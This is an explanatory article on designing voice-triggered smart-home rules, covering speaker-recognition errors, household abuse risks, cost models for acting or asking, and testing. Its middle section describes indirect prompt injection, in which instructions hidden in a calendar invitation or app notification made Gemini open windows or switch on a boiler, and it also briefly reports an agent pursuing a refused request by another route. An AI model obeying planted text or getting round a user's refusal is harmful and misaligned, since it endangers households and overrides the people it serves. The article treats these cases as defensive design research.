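Shangguan and colleagues tested the systems as released, without adjusting them to the recordings, so an assistant maker's own system may do better. The averages include three weak systems, but even the strongest had error rates of around 20–22% on accents and dialects. The 12 systems differed widely on emotional speech. Their average error rate was 21.0% when a voice was enrolled with neutral speech and tested with happy speech.

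Trigger phrases are short, which makes it hard to recognize the speaker. "Goodnight" takes less than a second to say. *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) presents a method for short clips that cut the equal error rate on one-second speech to 8.3%, less than half that of the system it started from. At that rate, an assistant would reject an owner who said "goodnight" every night about 30 times a year (365 × 0.083), and it would accept about one in 12 attempts by other people. Saying "Alexa" first gives the system more speech to compare.

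*HyVox* (2026) tested eight household sizes and found that, for any given rate of wrongly accepted speakers, the system rejected members more often in larger households. This is probably because each additional stored voice is another that a guest might resemble.

Some assistants could also refine their voice profiles as people talk, but they might add one person's speech to another's profile. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) varied how similar an utterance had to be before the system used it to update a profile. The system made 115 wrong authorisations at a threshold of 0.50, 32 at 0.54, and none at thresholds from 0.58 to 0.66. The threshold for recognising a speaker stayed at 0.489 throughout, so an assistant should require a closer match to update a profile than to recognise a speaker.

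### When one person's rule affects another

Suppose one partner is too warm at night and adds "turn off the heating" to the goodnight rule. The other partner, who is always cold, says "Alexa, goodnight", and the bedroom cools down. Speaker recognition can't prevent this, because both partners are allowed to set off the rule. The cold partner needs to know that the rule has changed and be able to change it back.

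*You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of how families manage energy at home, describes how a personal preference built into a smart-home system can take on "the appearance and durability of a household decision". The study found that the authority to turn preferences into rules was gendered, and that some family members had less access to the controls. Smart-home researchers call the person who manages the devices the "smart home driver". According to *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020), this person often controls what the other occupants can do and takes a leading role when something goes wrong. *You, Me, and IoT* (2020) cites interviews in which smart-home users wanted limits on devices in private rooms and on who could change a device's configuration.

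In abusive relationships, one person can use the same control to harm the other. *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with three survivors and 17 advocates who support survivors. It reports 39 instances of abuse through connected devices, including hidden trackers and harassment with thermostats and light bulbs, and identifies 21 barriers to dealing with such abuse. Survivors struggled to prove the abuse, partly because devices rarely show signs of misuse, and stopping it was nearly impossible for those who still lived with the abuser. The interviews can't establish how common such abuse is, and they concern connected devices in general. A spoken trigger could make the cause even harder to find, because the victim's own words might start the action while the person who made the rule was somewhere else.

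Every adult in the home should therefore be able to see the rules for shared rooms and who created them, and to suspend a rule they object to. *You Can't Just Automate It* also recommends that family members, including children, have real opportunities to challenge household arrangements.

But these protections can help an abuser too. *On the Principle of Accountability* gives the example of a husband who monitors a smart lock to see when others come and go. A log of who said "goodnight" and when would provide similar information, so the assistant should show who created a rule without showing everyone who set it off. An abuser could also suspend a rule that a survivor relies on to lock the door. No permission setting solves this, because the software can't detect which partner needs protection from the other. People must be able to open the doors by hand from inside, regardless of the rules.

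### Rules planted through a calendar invitation

A stranger can sometimes create a rule without speaking to the assistant. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, demonstrated this with Google's Gemini. The technique, called indirect prompt injection, hides instructions for a language model in material the model reads for the user.

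The researchers put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, Gemini read the title and treated it as a request from the user. The planted rule stayed in the conversation, and when the user later said an everyday word such as "thanks", Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. The researchers used only their own accounts and homes.

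The stranger had no right to create the rule, but speaker recognition would not have stopped this attack, because the user spoke the trigger word and was allowed to operate the windows.

Nassi and colleagues assessed 14 outcomes, including spam, stolen emails and secret video streaming. They rated the impact of each by its worst effect on the user's money, daily life, safety or privacy. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, where higher scores mean an easier attack. By their criteria, the home attacks score as follows for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and user involvement:

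(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

Anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely". The attacker needed little more than a laptop and the victim's email address. Opening the windows was a critical risk, since a burglar could climb in or someone could photograph the occupants. The boiler and the lights were high risks. The paper rates 73% of the threats as high to critical, but only ten of the 14 it lists, or 71%, have those ratings. The figure would be 73% if the video attack, which worked through both calendar invitations and email, were counted twice.

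The researchers then estimated the risk if Google adopted a combination of defences, such as separating the assistant's components and asking the user before acting on outside material. They assumed that an attacker would then need advanced AI skills, powerful computers, inside knowledge and months of preparation:

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

This reduces the likelihood to "unlikely" and the window attack to a medium risk. However, the cut-off for "unlikely" is 1.2, so one more point on any of the six scores would raise the average to 1.33 and make the window attack a high risk again. The estimate is also a judgement about attackers, not a test of the defences.

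The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published that June, describes classifiers that filter out malicious instructions, reminders to the model to ignore them, and confirmation requests for risky actions. In its statement in the paper, Google calls the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working. Google also thanks the researchers and says it had fixed the problems and tested its defences by repeating the original attacks with variations.

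On 17 August 2025, SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, reported a new attack to Google. The attack used notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack and could also control home devices, according to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*. The Hacker News (2026) explains that the attack simulated the user's consent. It could save false information in Gemini's long-term memory and set up daily tasks, whereas the planted home rules from the earlier study lasted only for one conversation. Google confirmed in November 2025 that it had dealt with the problem, and SafeBreach published the details in June 2026. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that researchers found no evidence of real-world exploitation.

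In August 2025, Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* described such attacks as "exceedingly rare", but quoted Andy Wen, a Google security manager, who expected the problem to be "with us for a while". Writing for Google in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (April 2026) said that this is not a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". A home assistant therefore needs protections that still work when a model mistakes a stranger's text for a request.

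### Five defences and their costs

The most important protection is to accept rules only from what the user says or types directly to the assistant. If an invitation contains a rule to unlock the back door when somebody says "goodnight", the assistant may read the invitation aloud, but the code that saves rules should refuse the rule. That code has to check where the request actually came from, because a model that has read the invitation may wrongly attribute the request to the user. The assistant should also run only triggers from its saved table of rules. Otherwise, an instruction that remains in the conversation, like the one in the "thanks" attack, could work without being saved.

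This makes it harder to use legitimate instructions from other people. A user could no longer say "Set up the rules in my sister's email" and have the assistant do it in one step. The assistant could instead propose each rule for the user to approve.

A voice on television could also dictate a whole rule as if it were the user. Speaker recognition is more useful when someone creates a rule than when someone sets one off, because "When I say goodnight, lock the doors, turn off the lights and arm the alarm" takes several seconds to say. In tests by Shangguan and colleagues, three-second clips had less than a sixth of the error rate of half-second clips.

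Recording where each rule came from would help people find and remove a bad rule, though it wouldn't prevent one. For the goodnight rule, the assistant could store who taught it, when, whether they spoke or typed, and whether the assistant had read any outside text in that conversation. If an invitation turned out to be malicious, the household could review every rule saved after the assistant read it. The partner in the cold bedroom could ask who had changed the heating. Recording this takes no effort from the user, but it requires storing more personal data, and the record will name the wrong person if a couple shares an account.

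The assistant should also show new and changed rules to every adult they affect. A message such as "'Goodnight' now turns off the heating" would have warned the cold partner before bedtime. It could also expose a planted rule already in the table. People may stop reading these messages if they get too many, so minor lighting changes could go into a weekly list, while changes to locks, alarms and heating appear immediately. Someone without the app needs a spoken or printed version. In an abusive household, the messages would also let the abuser see rules that a survivor had created.

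Refusing everyday words as triggers for risky actions would have blocked "thanks" as a trigger for opening windows. An attacker could choose a rarer word, but would then have to get the user to say it. "Goodnight" on its own could still turn off the lights, but a rule that also locks the doors and arms the alarm would need either "Alexa" before it or a rarer phrase such as "operation bedtime". Users would then have to remember a longer phrase. It may also be harder to say for someone with a speech impairment, who should be able to choose a short, distinctive sound or a button instead.

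Requiring a recognised speaker for locks and alarms would block most television voices and guests. It would also stop the visiting sister from locking up, unless the household added her voice for her stay. Voice profiles also raise privacy concerns. Fortune reported in 2017 that US federal and state laws treat them as private biometric data.

The voice check causes the most trouble for people whose speech the system recognises poorly. With an error rate of 20%, close to what the best systems achieved on accents and dialects, the assistant would reject a genuine "goodnight" on about 73 nights a year. Lowering the threshold for everyone would make the assistant accept more strangers' voices. Instead, the household should be able to use a PIN, a phone or a bedside button for the same actions, and anyone should be able to choose one of these without first failing the voice check.

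## Deciding whether to act, ask or stay silent

An assistant can hear "goodnight" correctly, match it to the right rule, confirm that the speaker is allowed to trigger the rule, and still be unsure whether the speaker meant it as a command. It then has to run the rule, ask, or do nothing. The best choice depends on how likely the speaker is to have meant a command and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

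### The cost of each choice

Let p be the probability that the user meant to fire the rule, and let F, M and A be how bad a false firing, a missed firing and asking are, respectively. Any unit works if all three share it. Here, 1 is the annoyance of the lights going out at the wrong moment.

- Acting costs (1 − p)F on average, because it is a mistake only if the user didn't mean the command.
- Staying silent costs pM on average, because it is a mistake only if the user did mean it.
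- Asking costs A, if the answer is reliable.

If the assistant couldn't ask, it should act whenever acting costs less than silence:

(1 − p)F < pM
F < p(F + M)
p > F / (F + M)

Asking is better than staying silent when A < pM, which means p > A/M. It is better than acting when A < (1 − p)F, which means p < 1 − A/F. Asking is therefore best when p lies between A/M and 1 − A/F. That range exists only if A is smaller than FM/(F + M). If A is larger, the assistant does better to guess than to ask.

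The costs in these three cases are invented, but their proportions are plausible.

| Action | F | M | A | Stay silent | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the lights | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | p below 0.5 | Never | p above 0.5 |
| Arm the alarm | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | p below 0.1 | p from 0.1 to 0.95 | p above 0.95 |
| Unlock the front door | 50 | 2 | 0.5 | p below 0.25 | p from 0.25 to 0.99 | p above 0.99 |

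For the lights, asking is never the best option. It is better than staying silent only when p is above 0.6, and better than acting only when p is below 0.4. Even when p is 0.5 and the assistant is most uncertain, guessing has an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the loss from asking.

For the alarm, an assistant that couldn't ask would act if the probability that the user meant to trigger it was above 10/15, or about 0.67. When the probability is somewhat above or below that threshold, a quick question is better than a guess. The harms from the two kinds of error differ most for the door. Failing to unlock it does little harm because the person outside can use a key, but unlocking it by mistake could let in a stranger, so the assistant should be almost certain before it unlocks the door without asking.

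If one phrase starts several actions, their F values add up, and so do their M values. A rule that turns off the lights and arms the alarm has F = 11 and M = 6, so its range for asking is 0.08 to 0.95, almost the same as for the alarm alone.

### Where the probability comes from

The assistant has to estimate p, the probability that the utterance is a command, from evidence such as the detector's score, the speaker's voice and the time of night. The estimate also depends on how often people say the phrase without meaning it as a command. In the earlier example of a household that says "goodnight" 40 times a week, one in five utterances that the classifier accepts isn't a command, so p is 0.80. The assistant should then turn off the lights without asking but ask before arming the alarm.

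That means the assistant would ask about eight questions a week, fewer than two of them about a "goodnight" that wasn't a command. If the household switched to "operation bedtime" and said it only once a week without meaning it as a command, p would rise to about 0.99 and the assistant could arm the alarm without asking. A distinctive phrase therefore reduces both questions and false firings.

Other cues can raise or lower p. *OmniSmartHome* (2026), a benchmark for home assistants, pairs each spoken request with surrounding cues from a camera and microphones, including gestures and the direction of sounds. Looking something up is usually less trouble for the household than answering a question. CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants used in *TRACE* (2026), includes ambiguous requests where the assistant should ask the driver only if it can't resolve the ambiguity itself. A home assistant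 could likewise check whether Sam's phone is on the home network before asking whether everyone is home.

A language model can also estimate p directly. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model to list what the user might want and give each possibility a probability. The model then predicts the possible answers to a question, revises the probabilities for each answer, and calculates how much asking would improve its final choice on average. It asks only if that gain exceeds the penalty for asking. The rule for p, F, M and A is this method with two possible intentions and one question. A reliable answer removes the expected loss from guessing, so the gain from asking is the smaller of (1 − p)F and pM.

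The usual alternative is to ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. One threshold can't suit both a lamp and a lock, because a mistake with the lock matters more. Dong and colleagues found a similar problem in a test that mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. When each question lowered the score by 0.01, their method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed threshold. Across all their tests, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The method still relies on the model's own probabilities, which can be wrong.

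Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.97 that the user meant to trigger an action, when the true probability is 0.80. The error doesn't matter for the lights, because acting is the best choice at either value. For the alarm, the assistant acts when it should have asked, and the average loss rises from 0.5 to 2. Overconfidence does the most damage where acting by mistake has serious consequences. An underconfident model wastes the household's time with extra questions.

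A maker can check the estimates against what users turned out to want. About 95 in 100 utterances that the model rates at 0.95 should have been commands. This check works for lights but is difficult for a front door, where the assistant would have to distinguish one mistake in 100 from three. A phrase said once a night takes more than three months to produce 100 cases, so the maker would have to pool data from many homes. Until then, the door should require a PIN or another confirmation, however high the estimate is.

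### Five ways to check

A spoken question is only one way to find out what the user wants.

| Form | What the household hears | If nobody replies |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Shall I arm the alarm?" | The alarm stays off |
| Choice of two readings | "Just the lights, or lock up as well?" | Nothing happens |
| Delayed action | "Arming the alarm in 30 seconds. Say 'stop' to cancel." | The alarm arms |
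| Action with undo | "Lights off. Say 'undo' to turn them back on." | The lights stay off |
| Harmless part only | "The lights are off. The doors are still unlocked." | The doors stay unlocked |

Asking the user to choose between two meanings, such as the lights or the locks, gives the assistant more information than a yes-or-no question, but it helps only if one of the two is right. If the user was talking to a partner, neither is right, and "Was that for me?" would be a better question.

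People often act without asking when a mistake is easy to fix. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines conversations in which one person gives instructions and another builds with blocks. After a vague instruction, a human builder went ahead, got it wrong, corrected it and asked "like that?". A language model given the same instruction offered two possible interpretations before it moved anything. An assistant can likewise act first when an unclear phrase controls lights, but it should ask first when the phrase controls a lock.

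Being able to undo an action reduces F. If a spoken "undo" cuts the harm of wrongly turning off the lights from 1 to 0.2, the threshold for acting falls from 0.5 to 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17. Undo helps little with unlocking a front door, since locking it again doesn't remove someone who has already come in.

Acting after a countdown can be better than asking because the user doesn't have to answer when the assistant is right. For the alarm with p = 0.80, if somebody cancels nine out of ten mistaken actions in time, the average loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.2, plus the small annoyance of the announcement, compared with 0.5 for a question. But if the "goodnight" came from a television in an empty room, nobody will cancel, and the average loss rises to 2. The assistant should use a countdown only when it has good reason to think that someone can hear it.

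Doing only the harmless part of a rule is safe only if the assistant says what it has not done, because a user who sees the lights go off may assume the whole rule has run. This approach suits a rule whose risky part can wait a minute, such as locking the doors while Sam is outside putting out the bins.

### What counts as a yes

All of this assumes the assistant understands the reply. The user may be saying "yes" to a child who has just asked for water. "Okay" may mean "do it", or only "I heard you". Neither word answers a question that offers a choice, such as "Just the lights, or lock up as well?" The device may also hear either word from a television while it is listening for a reply.

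If the assistant takes the reply the wrong way with probability e, asking costs:

A + e[(1 − p)F + pM]

For the front door, with e = 0.05, asking is best only when p is between 0.68 and 0.99. With reliable answers, the lower limit was 0.25. When p is between 0.25 and 0.68, the assistant should now leave the door locked without asking, because a stray "yes" could open it. For risky actions, the assistant can reduce e by asking for a reply that people are unlikely to say by chance, for example with the prompt "Say 'unlock the front door' to confirm."

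A user can clearly agree to an action but attach a condition. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested personal assistants on simulated users. An automatic check looked for user messages that gave the assistant permission to act when the script didn't allow it. The check skipped sentences containing words such as "wait", "until", "if" or "once I have confirmed", because a delayed or conditional go-ahead doesn't permit the assistant to act yet. It also skipped "I will go ahead with the booking", because the speaker is describing their own next step.

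The researchers used this check to keep the simulated users on script, so it doesn't show whether assistants follow the same principle. Home assistants should still follow it. If a user says "Yes, once Sam's in", the assistant doesn't have permission to act until Sam is home. It should store the condition, confirm it ("I'll lock up when Sam gets home") and act when Sam arrives.

Li and colleagues also link each approval to one action. When the simulated assistant wants to send an email that needs approval, the software holds the email under an identifier, and a later "yes, go ahead" releases only that email. A home assistant needs the same link. If it asks about the alarm and the back door in separate questions, a single "yes" shouldn't approve both. An unanswered question should also expire, so that a "yes" ten minutes later doesn't arm the alarm.

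Li and colleagues tell their assistant to treat a question about whether it is ready or able to do something as a question, not as an order. This instruction would need changing for a home, because "Can you lock up?" is the ordinary polite way to ask the assistant to lock up, and a user who gets the answer "Yes, I can" will have to ask again. The instruction is still sensible for "Are you ready to lock up?"

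### Whether assistants ask at the right times

The most relevant recent test is *SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities. It gives 13 language models typed requests, 150 of them ambiguous, in simulated homes. For "Use the oven to heat up my lunch", the assistant should ask how long to heat it. For "I am going to rest for a while", the user in one task wanted light music, though another household might well want darkness. The models could succeed by asking a suitable question or by working out the right action from the state of the home.

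The models did the task in two ways. In one, they received a summary of the whole home and had to respond at once. In the other, they started with a basic list of rooms and devices and looked up the rest step by step.

| Model | Ambiguous requests handled correctly, responding at once | Ambiguous requests handled correctly, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 92.0% |
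| GPT-5.4 | 78.0% | 84.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 60.7% | 52.0% |

All of the 13 models except MiniMax M2.7 did better when they worked step by step than when they had to respond at once. The researchers examined DeepSeek-V3.2's failures and found that it tended to act on too little information when it had to respond at once. The first three models in the table also carried out 93% to 94% of simple commands correctly when working step by step, so they weren't getting good scores by asking about everything.

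These results are encouraging for an assistant that checks the home before it acts. But every request in the benchmark was meant for the assistant, so the models never had to decide whether a "goodnight" was a request. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they would choose between asking and staying silent.

A model may be able to identify an ambiguous request and still not ask for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 general-knowledge questions, of which 575 had more than one possible meaning, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given the questions to answer, no model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The models asked even less often when the prompt included relevant Wikipedia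 passages.

The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old, and the SMH-Bench scores suggest that newer models handle ambiguity better. The passages may still affect newer models, though. That could be one reason models in SMH-Bench did worse when given a full summary of the home, although they also had less chance to check anything. A designer can avoid relying on the model's tendencies by having it output p and applying the cost rule in ordinary code.

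When an assistant asks also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave models computer tasks with a detail missing and supplied the detail at different points. In one set of tasks, models that never learned the true goal succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40% of tasks. Learning the goal a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, almost as high as when models had it from the start. Models that learned it 30% of the way through reached only 50%, and by 70% of the way through the information no longer helped.

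In a separate study of 300 sessions, the models could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through, which is far too late when the missing detail is the goal. Every task lacked a detail, so the 52% alone doesn't justify the paper's description of GPT-5.2 as asking too much.

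The assistant should ask before the first action that it can't easily reverse. This order matters even for a three-action bedtime rule, which is much shorter than an office task with dozens of steps, because a question about the alarm is useless once the alarm is on.

The assistant should also ask something specific. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), models tend to choose generic, safe questions that yield little information. If the assistant is unsure whether to act on "goodnight", "Sam is still out. Shall I arm the alarm anyway?" is a better response than "How can I help?" because it gives the user a reason to think before answering.

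### Approval by habit

A user who hears the same question every night may start saying yes without listening. If the user always says yes, the question prevents no mistaken actions, and the expected loss from asking is A + (1 − p)F, which is the annoyance of the question plus the expected loss from acting without asking.

Evidence of this habit comes from screens, not speech. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 and 2012 in which few people paid attention to permission screens when installing an app, and people accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs without much thought. Users of AI agents, which ask permission before running commands or changing files, seem to do the same. Of 16 people surveyed for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read the prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents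 YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports, users had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given them enough information to judge.

Sixteen people are too few for a reliable percentage. Some agent users also face hundreds of prompts in a session, far more than a household would hear. But people could easily get into the habit of saying yes to a bedtime question, because it comes at the same moment every night, in the same words, when they want to go to sleep, and the answer is nearly always yes.

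An assistant could easily misread repeated approval as trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that it may reflect fatigue or pressure to keep working. Thirty yeses in a row are therefore weak evidence that the user wants the assistant to stop asking. In the same study, one person refused several requests, and the agent carried on by another route. If a user says no when a home assistant offers to lock up, the assistant shouldn't then offer to lock just the front door.

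The remedy is to ask less often but keep the questions that matter. Li and colleagues summarise two user studies that support this. In one, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), an agent posted messages in a group chat for its user. People trusted the agent more, and felt more in control of their personal information, when it asked only about sensitive messages than when it asked about every message. In the other, He and colleagues (2025) found that approving every action took more effort and didn't increase trust.

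Commercial software agents mostly don't work this way yet. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that they rely heavily on asking the user each time, and that often the only alternative is an automatic reviewer the user has little control over. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identified one approach, screening actions by risk, that is claimed to combine few prompts with high security, but found no product that used it. The cost rule is a form of this screening, and it is easier to try in a home because the list of possible actions is short.

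"Don't ask me again" also needs limits because, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out, a permission given in advance may not fit a later situation. Someone tired of the alarm question might agree that the assistant will stop asking when they say "Alexa, goodnight" after ten and everyone is home. The assistant would still ask on the night when Sam is out.

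### Remembering how someone wants to be asked

A varies because people differ in how much they want an assistant to ask. One partner may want the assistant to ask before it locks anything, while the other finds every question irritating. People seldom state these preferences in advance, but they complain when the assistant gets it wrong and expect it to remember.

*Why Bother Me Again?* tests whether assistants remember users' preferences. Li and colleagues created four simulated users, each with 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as how it asks for missing details and what it may do without approval. Each preference had one setting for work and one for personal life. Over 99 sessions covering four months, the users revealed their preferences only by reacting to what the assistant did. For example, when an assistant sent a text without asking, one user replied that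 "anything going out to someone else needs to be run past me first". The researchers then tested whether the assistant chose the right setting in new situations.

| What the assistant had to go on | Right setting chosen |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.2% |
| No memory of earlier sessions | 49.6% |
| Three systems that search stored notes or messages | 49.9–50.0% |
| A file of notes included in every prompt | 59.2% |
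| The correct setting, stated in the prompt | About 99% |

The systems that searched their notes did no better than having no memory. They stored some of the complaints but rarely retrieved them, because they searched for text similar to the latest message and returned notes about the subject of earlier conversations. In a sample of the tests, these systems gave the model a relevant preference in 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the file.

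Assistants using the file were better at following a preference that had changed, but they often confused work preferences with personal ones. When a user's work and personal preferences differed, they applied one of them to both in more than a quarter of cases.

Even when the prompt stated how the user wanted to be asked for missing details, the models often asked too little and filled the gaps with assumptions. This shows that a complaint may not change an assistant's behaviour next time, even if the assistant has stored it. The users in the study were language models playing anonymised television characters, so the results can't show how much real people would mind.

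The assistant already keeps a record for each spoken trigger rule, so it can add a field for whom to ask and when, such as "Ask Priya before locking the doors; never ask about the lights." It then reads this preference whenever the rule matches, without having to search for it. Code can enforce the part about locks by holding the command until Priya approves. If Priya says, "You don't need to ask me that," the assistant should confirm what "that" covers before changing the field.

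### Emergency phrases

If a user defines a phrase that calls for help, missing it is far worse than acting on it by mistake, say M = 1,000 and F = 20. If the penalty for asking is still 0.5, the rule would have the assistant ask whenever the probability that the user meant to call for help is between 0.0005 and 0.975.

But if an intruder or a violent partner is in the room, asking "Shall I call the police?" can endanger the user by revealing what they are trying to do. If that danger makes A = 50, asking does more harm than a false call, so it is never the best choice. The assistant should then act silently whenever p is above 20/1,020, or about 2%.

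At a probability that low, about 50 of every 51 calls would be false. Much of the harm would fall on emergency services, so F = 20 is probably too low for a direct call to the police. A silent message to a neighbour who has agreed to check is a better first step. If F is only 1 for a mistaken message, the assistant can send it at a probability of about 0.1% and save the call for stronger evidence. The phrase should also be one that people never use in conversation, unlike "help me", which someone might say when they can't open a jar.

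*Noise-Agnostic Multitask Whisper Training* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for Korean phrases meaning "help me" and "save me". The researchers trained Whisper, a general speech recogniser, on a collection of emergency recordings. It correctly classified 98.54% of the test clips from that collection. Accuracy fell to 65.03% on 547 recordings the researchers made themselves with different microphones, 347 of people calling for help and 200 of background noise.

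To reduce false alarms, they trained the same model to recognise noise as well as speech, which raised accuracy on the new recordings to 88.48%. Their system discards any sound it classifies as noise before transcribing it. This prevents false alarms, but it also means the system ignores a cry for help that it mistakes for noise. On 51 clips of unfamiliar noise, some with people talking in the background, the noise classifier was right only 58.82% of the time. The accuracy figures also combine missed calls for help with false alarms, although missing an emergency phrase is much worse than raising a false alarm.

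In some emergencies, the assistant can speak aloud. Someone who has fallen in the bathroom may be glad to hear "Are you hurt? Shall I call an ambulance?" If the person doesn't answer, the assistant should call, since they may be unable to speak. In most other cases, by contrast, the assistant does not act when its question goes unanswered, so it would not lock the doors or turn on the alarm.

The assistant can't reliably tell a fall from an attack, so the user should choose a spoken or silent response when teaching the phrase, or teach a separate phrase for each. During a silent response, the device shouldn't light up, confirm aloud or show the message on a shared screen. Cancelling the response should require a private code, because an attacker who knows about the phrase could otherwise force the user to say "stop". The assistant usually notifies other adults about new rules, which would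 also reveal the phrase. It can leave out a rule that only sends its owner's call for help to a chosen contact, because that rule changes nothing in the shared rooms.

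## Testing the system and repairing rules that misfire

One successful "Alexa, goodnight" shows only that the rule can work. The assistant also has to ignore the phrase when it comes from a bedtime story or the television. If the user asked it to leave the hall light on while a sister was visiting, it has to stop doing so once she goes home. Testing this means saying many different things to the assistant and checking what happens in the house.

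### A test set for one rule

Suppose only adults in the household are allowed to trigger the full goodnight rule, which matches the exact wording of "goodnight" or any alternative on an approved list. The rule's test set needs at least seven kinds of case.

| Kind of case | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase | "Alexa, goodnight," from the owner at eleven | Run the rule |
| Paraphrase | "Alexa, night-night" | Run it if the phrase is on the list, otherwise offer to add it |
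| Confusable phrase | "Alexa, good light in here" | Don't run it |
| Mention | "Alexa, did I say goodnight?" | Answer the question |
| Speech to someone else | "Goodnight," to a partner just after the weather forecast | Nothing |
| Lapsed case | "Alexa, goodnight," a week after the sister has left | Run the rule and turn off the hall light too |
| Unauthorised speaker | "Alexa, goodnight," from the television | Don't run it |

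Each test case where the assistant should not act needs a matching case where it should, much as TriggerBench pairs live reminders with resolved ones. The lapsed case is paired with the same command given during the sister's visit, when the hall light should stay on. Without these pairs, an assistant that had lost the rule would pass most of the tests.

The tester should run the cases both as typed text and as recordings, except the television case, which has to be a recording. If "good light in here" passes as text but fails as a recording, the speech recogniser is at fault. The recordings should include tired voices, a running television and someone speaking from the landing, since people rarely say goodnight in a quiet room a metre from the device.

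The tester also has to check the device itself, not just the assistant's reply. *Helion* (2019) describes tests on Samsung's SmartThings platform in which fewer than ten random scenarios exposed three flaws. The platform sometimes dropped actions, including locking a door, and one model of lock stayed unlocked after the door closed unless somebody locked it from inside. If an assistant says "Goodnight, the doors are locked" after sending the command, a test that checks only its replies would miss the unlocked door in both situations.

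### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Three figures describe how the rule affects a household: false firings per week of ordinary speech, missed firings per hundred attempts, and questions per day. In this example, a household says "goodnight" 40 times a week and means it as a command seven times. The four assistants in this table are invented.

| Assistant | False firings a week | Missed firings per 100 attempts | Questions a day | Accuracy |
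|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 2 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Cautious | 0 | 29 | 0 | 95% |
| Never acts | 0 | 100 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Always asks | 0 | 0 | 5.7 | 100% |

The eager and cautious assistants both get 38 of the 40 utterances right, but they make different errors. About 104 times a year, the eager one locks somebody out or turns off the lights by mistake, and the cautious one leaves the door unlocked overnight. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors, and which is worse depends on how much harm each does. The assistant that always asks before acting gets a perfect score, but most households would be annoyed enough by the questions to switch it off within a week.

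Accuracy also depends on which sentences the tester counts. If the test included all 5,000 sentences the family spoke that week, the assistant that never acts would be right 99.86% of the time.

A maker should therefore report all three figures at the same settings. Otherwise it could quote the false firings from a strict threshold and the missed firings from a loose one. The report should also state how much speech a "week" contains, since a home with the television on all day gives the assistant many more chances to fire by mistake.

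### How many tests a door lock needs

Suppose the assistant hears 300 mentions of "goodnight" and never runs the rule. Its true rate of false firings could still be about 1%. If the rate is r and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no false firing in n tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05
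r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above 1% (3/300), 300 tests would all pass less than one time in 20.

This household says "goodnight" without meaning it as a command 33 times a week, or 1,716 times a year, so a false-firing rate of 1% would lock the doors and arm the alarm by mistake about 17 times a year. To show with the same confidence that this happens no more than once a year, the tester needs 3 × 1,716 = 5,148 mentions with no false firings. If one of them triggers the rule, the bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 8,100 mentions.

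A rarer phrase needs far fewer tests. If the household says "operation bedtime" only once a week without meaning it, 156 clean tests are enough to show the same limit on misfires. A rule that unlocks the front door needs a stricter limit. It would take 1,560 clean tests to show that an equally rare phrase unlocks the door by mistake no more than once in ten years.

These numbers assume that the tests are independent. Thirty sentences read by ten synthetic voices make 300 recordings, but a wording that causes an error in one voice will probably cause one in others. In the worst case, the recordings count as only 30 independent tests, and the bound is 10%.

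The tests must also resemble what people say at home. Deliberately difficult mentions of a trigger phrase help developers find faults, but the failure rate on them can't be used to estimate how many times a week the rule will fire falsely. Developers need a second set of cases, drawn from ordinary speech, to estimate that. Once a developer has used a failed case to repair the rule, passing it shows only that the repair works on that case. The final figures should come from cases that nobody used for tuning.

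### How people repair faulty rules

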